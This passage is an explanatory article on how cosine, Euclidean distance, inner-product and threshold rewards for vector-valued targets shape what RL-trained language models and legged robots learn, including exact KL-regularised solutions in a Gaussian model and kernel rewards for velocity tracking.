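# Reward functions for vector-valued targets: how cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and per-dimension thresholds shape what a policy learns

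## What a vector-valued target is and how a reward scores it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program produces a result, separate code scores it with a single number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring results more likely. In some tasks, the designer wants several measured properties to be right at once. For example, a text should become much more formal and slightly easier to read, or a robot should walk forward at one speed while turning at another. The target is then a vector, or list of numbers, but the reward is still one number, so the designer has to reduce the gap between target and result to that number. The usual ways of doing this differ in which results they score as good, and differ even more in which results they score as equally good.

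Vector-valued targets occur in several fields. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) ask language models to rewrite text so that attributes such as reading difficulty and length shift by given amounts. In robot control, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid in *STEP* to follow a command made of a planar velocity and a turning rate. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes hierarchical agents in which a "manager" sets intermediate goals for a "worker" and can express them as vectors. In multi-objective alignment, developers train one language model to balance aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in whatever proportions a user picks. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write these proportions into the prompt as percentages.

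### From an output to a vector

In the standard setup described by Klissarov and colleagues, an agent in some state takes an action, then receives a reward and a new state. The policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones discounted.

A language model roughly fits this framework. Lee and colleagues treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, and they reward only the finished response. In text tasks, the policy therefore has to learn about a target with several coordinates from a single number at the end of each response. A robot gets a reward at every control step, but each of those rewards is also a single number.

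A scorer is a function or model that measures one attribute of an output. It can be a fixed formula, like the Flesch-Kincaid grade that Chang and colleagues use for reading difficulty, or a trained classifier. *C$^3$TG* (2025), a method for controlling generated text, splits emotion into dimensions such as joy, sadness and love, scores each with a classifier, and sets a target value for each. An output's scores, in a fixed order, form its attribute vector.

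Requests are often relative to a starting point. Suppose a text scores 0.1 for formality and 0.6 for reading difficulty, on scales from 0 to 1, and the user wants 0.7 and 0.4. The requested change is the target minus the start:

t = (0.7, 0.4) − (0.1, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.2)

The minus sign means "easier to read". If the rewritten text scores 0.5 and 0.2, the achieved change, also measured from the starting scores, is a = (0.4, −0.4). If there is no starting point to measure from, as with a velocity command, a is the result itself.

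The reward formulas use three more quantities. The length of a vector, written ‖t‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, about 0.63 for the request above. The inner product t · a multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products, here 0.6 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.4) = 0.32. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

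A vector has a direction (the proportions between its coordinates) and a magnitude (its length), and the cosine depends only on direction. A vector of length zero has no direction, so the cosine is undefined for an output that changes nothing, and code that computes it must handle this case. For example, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) splits a velocity command into a speed and a direction, and gets the direction by dividing the command by the speed or a small constant, whichever is larger.

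### Four rewards and their ties

The distance reward falls as the result moves away from the target:

R = −‖a − t‖

Results at the same distance from the target t earn the same reward, so tied results form circles around t in two dimensions and spheres in three or more. Only t itself earns the maximum. Designers often square the distance or apply another function to it, which changes how steeply the reward falls but not which results tie. For language models with several objectives, *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalises the mean squared gap between the model's average scores and the user's preference vector only beyond an allowance, so average scores inside a small ball around that vector incur no penalty.

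The cosine reward drops magnitude:

R = (t · a) / (‖t‖ ‖a‖)

Cosine similarity gives the maximum score along a whole ray, which starts at the origin, the point of no change, and continues through and beyond the target. A hundredth of the requested change therefore scores as well as all of it, and so does double. Each lower score corresponds to a cone around that ray, which in two dimensions is a pair of rays, one on each side.

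The inner-product reward keeps magnitude but never stops paying for it:

R = t · a

This equals the length of t times the distance travelled in the requested direction. Points with equal reward form flat planes at right angles to t (straight lines in two dimensions). No point is best, because going further in the requested direction always adds reward until the scorers reach the end of their range or another penalty offsets the gain.

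This is often what the designer wants when the vector holds weights. Lee and colleagues multiply each objective's reward by the user's weight and add the results, so at 80% harmless and 20% helpful, one extra point of harmlessness adds as much reward as four extra points of helpfulness. Their weights express how important each objective is, not what score it should reach. He and colleagues use the preference vector both as weights and as a target, by adding a weighted sum of the objectives to their distance penalty.

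Threshold rewards check each attribute separately. A common version counts the attributes that land within a tolerance τ of their target:

R = number of attributes i with |aᵢ − tᵢ| ≤ τ

Every result inside a box around the target, with sides of 2τ, gets the top score. Two results that each miss one attribute also get the same score as each other, whichever attribute it is and however large the miss. Some thresholds are one-sided, such as the separate minimums for quality and diversity in *RELATE* (2026), a system for writing advertisements. Others are gradual. The length reward in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains a model to write very long texts, is at its maximum throughout a target range and declines steadily on either side.

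The crudest threshold is the sign test, which counts the attributes that moved the right way:

R = number of attributes i with aᵢ tᵢ > 0

Its top score covers an entire quadrant of the plane, or the corresponding corner region in higher dimensions.

The sets of outputs that receive the same reward differ in size as well as shape. Under the plain distance, cosine and inner-product rewards, these sets are thin surfaces or lines, so a small change to an output will usually raise or lower its score. Under a hard threshold, they fill whole regions. An output can move within such a region without changing its reward, and an output that misses the threshold may get no information about which direction would improve it.

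Working systems combine these forms. The reward in *STEP* includes a distance term for planar velocity, a separate penalty that grows as the cosine between the actual and commanded directions drops, and a penalty for turning error that applies only when the error exceeds both 0.1 and half the commanded rate. The direction penalty does not apply to commands of 0.1 or less, presumably because the direction of a near-zero velocity is mostly noise.

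### One request, four results

The invented example below illustrates the differences, using figures from the formulas above. The request is again (0.6, −0.2), which means much more formal and slightly easier to read. Four rewrites achieve the following changes.

| Result | Formality, reading difficulty | Cosine | Distance to target | Inner product | Correct signs | Attributes within 0.2 (inclusive) |
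|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.03, −0.01) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 2 | 2 |
| C | (0.6, 0.05) | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (0.9, −0.3) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |

A changes both attributes in the requested proportion but makes only one twentieth of the requested change. D also keeps the proportion but makes one and a half times the requested change. B moves both attributes in the right direction, but it adds too little formality and lowers difficulty by twice the requested amount. C hits the formality target exactly but makes the text slightly harder to read, when the user asked for it to be easier.

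C ranks first under the distance reward because its gap of 0.25 is the smallest in the table, even though it has a wrong sign. The cosine reward ties A and D for first place, so it cannot distinguish an almost untouched text from an overdone one. The inner-product reward scores D highest by a wide margin, and would score a more extreme rewrite even higher. The sign test ties A, B and D. Only B is within 0.2 of the target on both attributes, and its gap is exactly 0.2 on each. With a tolerance of 0.19, B would score zero, while A, C and D would each keep their one point.

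So each of the four is best, or tied for best, under some reasonable-looking reward. A user's choice among them would depend on things the formulas leave out, such as whether slightly harder text is a minor problem or a serious one.

### What decides between results that tie

The reward is the only information about an output's quality that is used in training. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method for language models, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Outputs with a positive result become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. If A and D are in the same group under a cosine reward, they get the same result, so the reward gives no basis for preferring either. If one becomes more common, it is for some other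 reason, most likely how easy it is to produce, the model's existing tendencies, or noise.

Differences in effort are easiest to see in robots. A target speed doesn't specify how the legs should move. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) added an energy penalty to a speed-tracking reward. Their four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, with no gait programmed in. At the lowest speed in simulation, the learned policy moved at 0.353 metres per second and a conventional controller at 0.360, so a reward for speed alone would score them almost alike. But the conventional controller used nearly three times as much energy per metre (87.0 against 30.7 in the paper's units).

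Habit means the tendencies that the policy had before training. Developers often tie a language model to its earlier self, the reference policy, with a KL penalty, a charge for assigning different probabilities to outputs than the reference policy does. The strength of the charge is a number called beta. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy under such a penalty gives each output y a probability proportional to

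π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / beta)

where π₀ is the reference policy. For two outputs with equal rewards the second factor is the same, so their odds stay exactly what they were before training. Near-ties behave in much the same way. Take C's small lead over B under the distance reward, 0.25 against 0.28, and a beta of 0.1. The lead multiplies the odds of C over B by only about 1.4, so a model that used to write results like B twice as often as results like C would still write more of B.

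A policy can keep old habits even without an explicit penalty for changing them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models with a success-or-failure reward and no KL term. They found that reinforcement learning moved the models less from their starting point than supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) did at similar performance on the new task. They also prove that, for success-or-failure rewards and under some regularity conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the fully successful policy closest to the starting one.

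Chance can also determine which output a policy learns. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, simulated a policy with twenty possible outputs, three of them correct and equally rewarded. Even when the policy started with equal probabilities, one correct output appeared more often in a batch than the others by chance. GRPO then reinforced that output more, which made it appear more often still, until the policy collapsed onto it. An output that becomes rare enough to drop out of the samples gets no reinforcement and is unlikely to come back.

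Taken literally, Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem implies that equally rewarded outputs keep their starting proportions, but in Lochab and colleagues' simulations they did not. A plausible reason is that the theorem models training as a series of exact reweightings of the policy's own outputs, while GRPO takes gradient steps that are estimated from a finite sample and favour outputs that are already common. Lochab and colleagues also set beta to zero, which removed the KL penalty that would have pulled the odds back towards their starting values.

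## Where training settles under each reward: a model that can be solved exactly

In a real training run, it is hard to separate the reward's effect on the final policy from the effects of chance and the policy's initial tendencies. This section uses a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which training always reaches the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty. The final policy then depends only on the reward, the reference policy and beta.

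### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = (average reward under π) − beta × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy, is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive for language models the formula given earlier for the best policy, which in full is

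π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / beta) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for R(y) and put the result into J. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π\*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(R / beta) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and describes how language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Dymetman also gives the condition for a best policy to exist, which is that exp(R / beta) has a finite average under the reference policy. Any reward with an upper limit meets this condition.

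Reward and beta enter the formula only as a ratio, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving beta. A beta of 0.1 can therefore be a weak penalty for one reward and a strong one for another. Lowering beta weakens the penalty, but it doesn't make a rare output more likely relative to a common one that scores equally well, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

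### A reference policy that changes texts at random

Suppose that the reference policy's achieved changes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation sigma in every attribute and no correlation between attributes. The probability density of a change a is then proportional to

exp(−‖a‖² / (2 sigma²))

All outputs with the same achieved change get the same reward, so the formula for π\* applies to changes as well as to outputs. Under π\*, the density of changes is this density multiplied by exp(R(a) / beta) and rescaled. The solutions and numbers that follow are calculations made for this reference, not published results.

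The numbers are for two attributes, sigma = 0.2 and the earlier request t = (0.6, −0.2), which has length 0.63. Before training, the changes have an average length of 0.25. About one in 150 is at least as long as the request, and most of those point in the wrong direction.

### Inner product and squared distance move the whole distribution

Let u be the vector of length 1 in the requested direction, and let the reward be u · a. The exponent of the new density is

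−‖a‖² / (2 sigma²) + (u · a) / beta

Completing the square turns this into

−‖a − (sigma² / beta) u‖² / (2 sigma²) + constant

which is the original bell curve with its centre moved to (sigma² / beta) u. The spread stays at sigma. With sigma = 0.2 the centre moves by 0.04 / beta, which is 0.5 at a beta of 0.08 and 2.0 at a beta of 0.02. It has no limit as beta falls.

Because u does not encode the target's length, requests for slight and drastic changes produce the same shift. If the reward uses t itself, as in the inner-product formula given earlier, the shift becomes (sigma² / beta) t. The policy would then hit every target on average only if beta equals sigma², which is 0.04 here. At half that beta, the average shift would be twice the target.

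The factor sigma² matters for the other rewards too. Moving the centre by a distance m produces a divergence of m² / (2 sigma²), so shifting an attribute that the policy hardly varies produces a large divergence. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the variance of a Gaussian reference policy goes to zero and the divergence goes to infinity.

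For the squared distance, R = −‖a − t‖², the exponent is

−‖a‖² / (2 sigma²) − ‖a − t‖² / beta

Both terms are quadratic, so the result is again a bell curve. Its centre is where the two pulls balance, a / sigma² = 2(t − a) / beta, which gives

mean = t × 2 sigma² / (beta + 2 sigma²)

The mean lies in exactly the target's direction but always falls short of it. With sigma = 0.2, it gets halfway there when beta is 0.08 and four fifths of the way when beta is 0.02. The standard deviation in each attribute also falls, from 0.20 to 0.14 at the larger beta and 0.09 at the smaller.

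The shortfall occurs because the squared distance is almost flat near the target, so the last bit of progress adds very little reward but still increases the KL penalty. In the Bayesian reading, the target acts like a noisy measurement with variance beta / 2, and the policy's new average falls between that measurement and its old average of zero.

The missing fraction, beta / (beta + 2 sigma²), is the same for large and small requests, so a designer who knew sigma could correct for it. With a sigma of 0.2 and a beta of 0.08, for example, rewarding closeness to 2t would put the mean at t. But the fraction is very sensitive to sigma. At a beta of 0.02, the mean moves four fifths of the way to the target if sigma is 0.2, but only one fifth if sigma is 0.05.

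With unsquared distance, the reward −‖a − t‖ rises at a constant rate all the way to the target, so the pull toward the target doesn't weaken as outputs get closer. The most likely change is exactly on target when beta is at most sigma² / ‖t‖, which is 0.063 here. The mean still falls short because outputs that miss are more often on the near side of the target than on the far side.

### Cosine and sign rewards leave the amounts alone

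Any change a can be split into a length and a direction. In the Gaussian reference policy the two are independent, and every direction is equally likely. The cosine reward depends only on the direction v, so exp(R / beta) multiplies the density of directions and leaves the density of lengths as it was:

new density = (reference density of the length) × exp((u · v) / beta) / constant

The directions now follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. Its concentration is 1 / beta, so the outputs cluster more tightly around the requested direction as beta falls. The average cosine is 0.96 at a beta of 0.08 and 0.99 at 0.02.

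The average length stays 0.25 at every beta, which is 40% of the length requested, and only one output in 150 moves as far as the user asked. The reward does not favour this small-magnitude solution. The policy moves by 0.25 on average because it did so before training, and a reference policy that made very large changes would keep making them.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with a manager module that sets a direction and a worker module that receives a cosine reward for moving in it. The paper assumes that the resulting movement follows the same von Mises-Fisher distribution, centred on the manager's direction, and uses this assumption to justify a cosine-based rule for training the manager. In the Gaussian model, the distribution can be derived rather than assumed, at least for the direction. The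 paper's assumption doesn't specify how far the worker moves.

The sign test splits a change into a sign and a size for each attribute. Before training, each sign is right half the time. The reward multiplies the density by exp(1 / beta) for every correct sign, so the odds of a correct sign become exp(1 / beta) to 1. That is about 7 to 1 at a beta of 0.5 and about 270,000 to 1 at 0.08. The sizes keep their reference distribution, with a mean of 0.16 in each attribute.

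At low beta the average change is therefore (0.16, −0.16) for every request that asks for more formality and less difficulty. For a request of (0.6, −0.2), that is about a quarter of the requested increase in formality and four fifths of the requested drop in difficulty. The cosine reward at least gets the proportions right.

### A tolerance box only multiplies what is already inside

Take the strict version of a threshold reward, which pays 1 if every attribute lands within τ of its target and 0 otherwise. Inside the box, the formula multiplies the reference density by exp(1 / beta). Outside, it changes nothing except the overall scale. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the pass rate of the best policy for any pass-or-fail reward. If the reference policy passes with probability A, the best policy passes with probability

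A × exp(1 / beta) / (1 − A + A × exp(1 / beta))

With τ = 0.2, the reference policy lands in the box 1.1% of the time. The best policy lands there 24% of the time at a beta of 0.3 and 99.6% of the time at a beta of 0.1.

Dymetman proves that as beta goes to zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, which drops every failing output and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the same end point for training without a penalty. Training therefore does not favour the centre of the box. The reference policy makes small changes more often than large ones, so the outputs cluster towards the side of the box nearest to no change. They all receive the full reward, although their average, (0.47, −0.14), is about a fifth shorter than the request.

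The formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a box with zero probability stays at zero. A Gaussian gives every box some probability, but it can be tiny. Suppose the user asks for (0.8, −0.2) and τ is 0.1. The reference policy then passes about once in 18,000 outputs. According to the formula, the best policy at a beta of 0.05 passes more than 99.9% of the time, but a training run that samples a few dozen outputs per prompt will almost never produce a pass. Without one, every output in the group scores zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

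Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove a general form of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For a given prompt, the size of the expected reward gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. When nearly all outputs earn the same reward, the gradient is therefore close to zero, even if that reward is very low. They found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark. Raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature did not adequately fix the problem, but a short initial phase of supervised training on worked examples helped. On some datasets, using only 1% of the inputs in this phase let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached when the phase used all of them.

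Rewarding each correct attribute separately makes learning easier. In the same example, the reference policy gets the difficulty right 24% of the time, so the policy can at least learn that part. It gets formality right in only about one output in 4,400. Distance and cosine rewards differ between almost any two outputs, so under this reference policy they provide a training signal from the first batch.

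### The five solutions in numbers

The table gives the average achieved change for the request (0.6, −0.2). The last column is the divergence from the reference policy, in natural-log units, at a beta of 0.02.

| Reward | Beta 0.08 | Beta 0.02 | Limit as beta goes to 0 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product with u | (0.47, −0.16) | (1.90, −0.63) | none | 50 |
| Squared distance | (0.30, −0.10) | (0.48, −0.16) | (0.60, −0.20) | 4.0 |
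| Cosine | (0.23, −0.08) | (0.24, −0.08) | (0.24, −0.08) | 2.4 |
| Sign test | (0.16, −0.16) | (0.16, −0.16) | (0.16, −0.16) | 1.4 |
| Box, τ = 0.2 | (0.47, −0.14) | (0.47, −0.14) | (0.47, −0.14) | 4.5 |

Comparing rewards within a single beta column can be misleading because their scales differ. At a beta of 0.08 the box looks better than the squared distance, but multiplying the squared distance by four would reverse that. Scale doesn't affect the limit column, where only the squared distance ends at the target. The divergences help to explain why the cosine and sign solutions are so easy to reach. The reference policy already makes plenty of short moves in roughly the right direction, and making those more common requires little divergence from it.

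### Where real training departs from the model

Real attributes are correlated. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make texts harder to read without mentioning formality, the rewrites tended to become more formal too. If the two attributes have a correlation of 0.6 in the Gaussian model, the squared distance with a beta of 0.08 gives an average change of (0.24, 0.01), so the text gets very slightly harder to read although the user asked for easier text. Lowering beta to 0.02 restores the right sign, with an average change of (0.42, −0.07). The cosine reward preserves the distribution of lengths within each direction, and a correlated reference policy makes shorter moves in directions that go against the correlation. At low beta, the average length for this request therefore drops from 0.25 to 0.17.

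Attributes also have limits, since Chang and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 and clip values outside that range. A text that starts at a formality of 0.1 can gain at most 0.9, so the inner-product result of 1.90 is impossible. Outputs would instead cluster at the top of the scale.

A neural network may be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens, each chosen from three options. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, but the model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one. Nine sequences pass, and the ideal policy would spread its probability over all of them. At a beta of 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at 0.1 it puts 97% on a single sequence. The same may happen inside a tolerance box, where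 a real policy could settle on one kind of passing rewrite rather than spread out as the formula predicts. Dymetman also reports that gradient training collapsed at low beta even in a version of the model that could represent the ideal policy.

Training also usually stops before the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, under idealised learning, the log of the odds between two outcomes changes linearly. If it changes in proportion to the difference in reward, a run that stops early resembles the exact solution at a higher beta. Under the squared distance, the shortfall is then larger than the nominal beta implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives some support for treating early stopping like a KL penalty, since it notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence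 reaches a set threshold.

These numbers are therefore hard to apply to a particular training run. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model on several tasks with betas from 0.001 to 0.3. At 0.3, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight tries was 83% on one task and 21% on another. One reason to expect such differences is that the beta needed for a given pass rate depends on how often the reference policy already passes. Under Dymetman's formula, a 90% pass rate needs a beta of 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Chang and colleagues trained with a squared-distance reward and a beta of 0.01. The Gaussian model with sigma = 0.2 would predict 89% of the requested change at that beta, but their beta is not the same quantity as the formula's, because their loss averages over tokens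 and contains a second term that ties the policy to its reference.

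## Euclidean distance: matching the whole vector

In the Gaussian model, only the distance reward makes the average change converge to the target as the KL penalty weakens. Designers still have to choose how steeply the reward falls with distance. That choice affects how strongly training corrects large and small errors, and what a policy does when it can't predict the effect of its changes.

### Constant, growing and fading pull

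Let e be the distance between result and target, and call the slope of the reward its pull. This is the reward gained per unit of movement straight towards the target. Three forms are common:

- plain distance, R = −e, with a pull of 1
- squared distance, R = −e², with a pull of 2e
- an exponential kernel, R = exp(−e² / s), with a pull of (2e / s) × exp(−e² / s)

The kernel turns an error e into a score between 0 and 1, and s sets the kernel's width. Its pull is strongest at e = √(s / 2) and weakens for smaller or larger errors. The table gives pulls calculated for this reference, with s = 0.25.

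| Distance to target | Plain | Squared | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.72 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.001 |

Policy-gradient training compares the rewards of sampled outputs rather than computing these slopes. Two outputs at similar distances from the target differ in reward by roughly the slope times the difference in their distances. Squared distance therefore gives nearly equal rewards to outputs close to the target, while a kernel does so for outputs far from it.

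The training algorithm can reduce these differences. GRPO divides each output's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group, so a prompt whose outputs are all far from the target doesn't automatically get a larger update under squared distance than one whose outputs are all close. An algorithm without this division gives the distant prompt more weight.

The forms also differ in how an error in one attribute affects the pull on another. Suppose formality is off by 0.6 and reading difficulty by 0.1. Squared distance is a sum over attributes, so its pull on reading difficulty is 0.2 regardless of the error in formality. Under plain distance, the pull on reading difficulty is 0.1 divided by the total distance, or 0.16, and it rises to 1 once formality is right. With a kernel on the total distance, the pull similarly rises from 0.18 to 0.77. Plain distance and joint kernels therefore tend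 to correct the largest error first and the small ones later.

All of this assumes that 0.1 means about the same thing on every attribute, which depends on how the designer scales them.

### Kernels in legged robots

Robots that follow velocity commands are a standard use of the kernel. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal in simulation, with thousands of copies practising at once. Their reward has nine terms. The two that track the command are

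exp(−‖v\* − v‖² / 0.25) and exp(−(ω\* − ω)² / 0.25)

where v is the planar velocity, ω is the turning rate, and the stars mark commanded values. The first term has twice the weight of the second. Most of the others penalise unwanted motion, torque, collisions and jerky control. The form is still in use: *PDM* (2026), an imitation-learning method for legged robots, tracks planar velocity with a kernel whose s is 0.2.

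Whether a kernel is wide or narrow depends on the size of the command. With s = 0.25, a robot that stands still under a command of 1 metre per second gets 2% of the velocity reward. Under a command of 0.25 metres per second it gets 78%, and it also avoids most of the torque penalty. Rudin and colleagues separately check the distance covered, but they use it to adjust the terrain and not the reward, moving a robot to easier ground if it covers less than half the commanded distance in an episode.

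Designers also choose between one joint kernel and several separate ones. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies one kernel with s = 1 to the squared distance over forward, sideways and turning velocity together. A turning error of 1 radian per second then cuts the whole tracking reward by 63%, however well the robot tracks the other two velocities. With Rudin and colleagues' separate kernels, a robot that ignored turning would lose at most a third of the tracking reward. A joint kernel makes it harder to trade one attribute for another, but an attribute that the policy can't yet control will weaken the signal for all the others.

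In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) train a humanoid to copy kung fu and dance moves. Although a kernel reward is nearly flat far from the target, they prefer it to a negative error because it is bounded, makes training more stable and makes the reward terms easier to weight against each other. They also warn that if the kernel's width is badly chosen, improvement barely changes the reward. Every attempt scores close to 1 if the kernel is much wider than the typical error, and close to 0 if it is much narrower.

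Xie and colleagues use the kernel exp(−x / σ), where x is usually a mean squared error. In a simplified model of training, they derive that the best σ equals the average error of the final policy. This is plausible because the slope with respect to x has size exp(−x / σ) / σ, which for a given x is largest when σ = x. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so they start with a large σ and keep a running average of the error. Whenever that average drops below σ, they lower σ to match, and they never raise it. *Agility Meets Stability* (2025) extends the method to many motions at once, with separate values of σ for each motion and for different parts of the body.

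Another remedy is to add a term that keeps pulling at long range. *HuMBLE* (2026), also on humanoid motion, scores each normalised error e as 5 exp(−e / 10) − e². The exponential term contributes a nearly constant pull of about 0.5 and the squared term contributes 2e, so the exponential dominates below an error of about 0.25 and the square dominates above it. The combined pull doesn't disappear near the target, as it does with squared distance alone, and it doesn't fade far away.

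Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) directly compared squared distance with an exponential kernel in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They trained the four-legged robot Raibo with each reward, using the same constraints on its motion. The mean velocity-command error was 0.498 with the squared reward and 0.367 with the exponential, but torque use was 19% higher with the exponential. They attribute the lower error to the exponential's steeper slope near zero.

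For planar velocity, the kernel's shape can't be the whole explanation. They use s = 1, so at equal weight the exponential's slope is 2e × exp(−e²), which is never steeper than the square's 2e. But they also raised the tracking weight from 10 to 200 and the torque coefficient from 0.005 to 0.03. The larger tracking weight made the slope near zero steeper, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kernel from that of the weights. The exponential's boundedness seems to make large weights practical, since a weight of 200 on a squared error would produce very large penalties early in training.

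### Hedging when the effect of a change is uncertain

The KL penalty is one reason a policy trained on squared distance falls short of the target. Uncertainty is another, and it applies even without the penalty.

A policy can't always predict whether an edit will raise or lower a score. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a trained model made a news text less formal by adding casual filler, which lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. Because the reading-difficulty formula counts sentence length, the text's grade level rose from 9.9 to 12.6 even though the wording was more colloquial.

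The cost of this uncertainty can be worked out exactly in a simple case (the results here are calculations made for this reference). Suppose the request is a change of size a, and the policy picks the right sign only with probability p. If it makes a change of size m, its expected squared error is

p (a − m)² + (1 − p)(a + m)²

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = (2p − 1) a

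If the policy is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the best change is 0.4a. Its expected squared error is 0.84a², compared with a² for no change and 1.2a² for the full change. The full change is better than no change only when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, the best change is zero.

With plain distance, the expected error for m between 0 and a is a − (2p − 1)m. If p is above one half, this error falls until m reaches a, so the policy should make the full change even if it is right only 51% of the time. The result differs from that for squared distance because the median minimises absolute error, while the mean minimises squared error.

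Plain distance can still produce hedging when several attributes are uncertain at once. If two requested changes are the same size and their signs are independent, making both in full is best only when p, the probability of getting each sign right, is above about 0.66.

Under a kernel, the best change depends on the size of the request. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.7, it is 0.43a for a request of 0.1, 0.74a for a request of 0.3, and almost all of a for a request of 1. Small requests fall within the part of the kernel that resembles a squared error. For large requests, the wrong sign scores close to zero even with a compromise, and compromising would lose most of the reward for the right sign.

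Uncertainty about the size of an effect also causes shrinkage under squared distance. If the requested change is t, the intended change is m, and the result varies around m with a standard deviation of half m, the expected squared error is (m − t)² + 0.25m², which is smallest when m = 0.8t.

Under squared distance, a policy does best by scaling back each attribute according to its uncertainty about that attribute, which can alter the direction of the result as well as its length. Take the earlier request of (0.6, −0.2), and suppose the policy always gets the sign right for formality but only 70% of the time for reading difficulty. Its best change is (0.6, −0.08), about 11 degrees away from the requested direction. An evaluator who saw only this result might conclude that the policy neglects reading difficulty, even though the smaller change is the best response to its uncertainty.

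### Splitting the distance into two kinds of error

Chang and colleagues built a framework that measures these errors for text rewriting. It places the source text, the request and the rewrite in a shared "goal-space" with four attributes:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word.
- Formality is the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
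- Lexical diversity measures how long a text runs before its words become repetitive.
- Length is based on the word count.

They chose fixed formulas so that any error in the results would come from the language model and not from a learned scorer. But the formulas only partly match other judgements. When asked which of two versions was more formal or which was harder to read, Llama3.1-8B agreed with the formulas about 73% of the time on each question.

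One unit on each axis spans the middle 95% of the 8,303 seed texts. A shift of 0.1 is therefore about one school grade on the reading difficulty axis, and about 143 words on the length axis.

Their main measure, steering error, is the plain distance ‖t − a‖ between requested and achieved change. They split it into a part along the request and a part at right angles to it. The first, divided by the length of the request, is miscalibration:

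miscalibration = |1 − (t · a) / ‖t‖²|

The second, divided by the length of the achieved change, is orthogonality. The request has no component at right angles to itself, so all of the error in that direction comes from the achieved change, and the ratio is the size of the sine of the angle θ between the two:

orthogonality = |sin θ|

The two parts are the sides of a right triangle, which gives

(steering error)² = (miscalibration × ‖t‖)² + (orthogonality × ‖a‖)²

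In the earlier example with four rewrites, rewrite B changed formality by 0.4 and reading difficulty by −0.4. Its miscalibration is 0.2 and its orthogonality is 0.45, so most of its distance from the target is perpendicular to the requested direction. Rewrite D kept the requested proportions but went one and a half times as far as requested, so its miscalibration is 0.5 and its orthogonality is 0.

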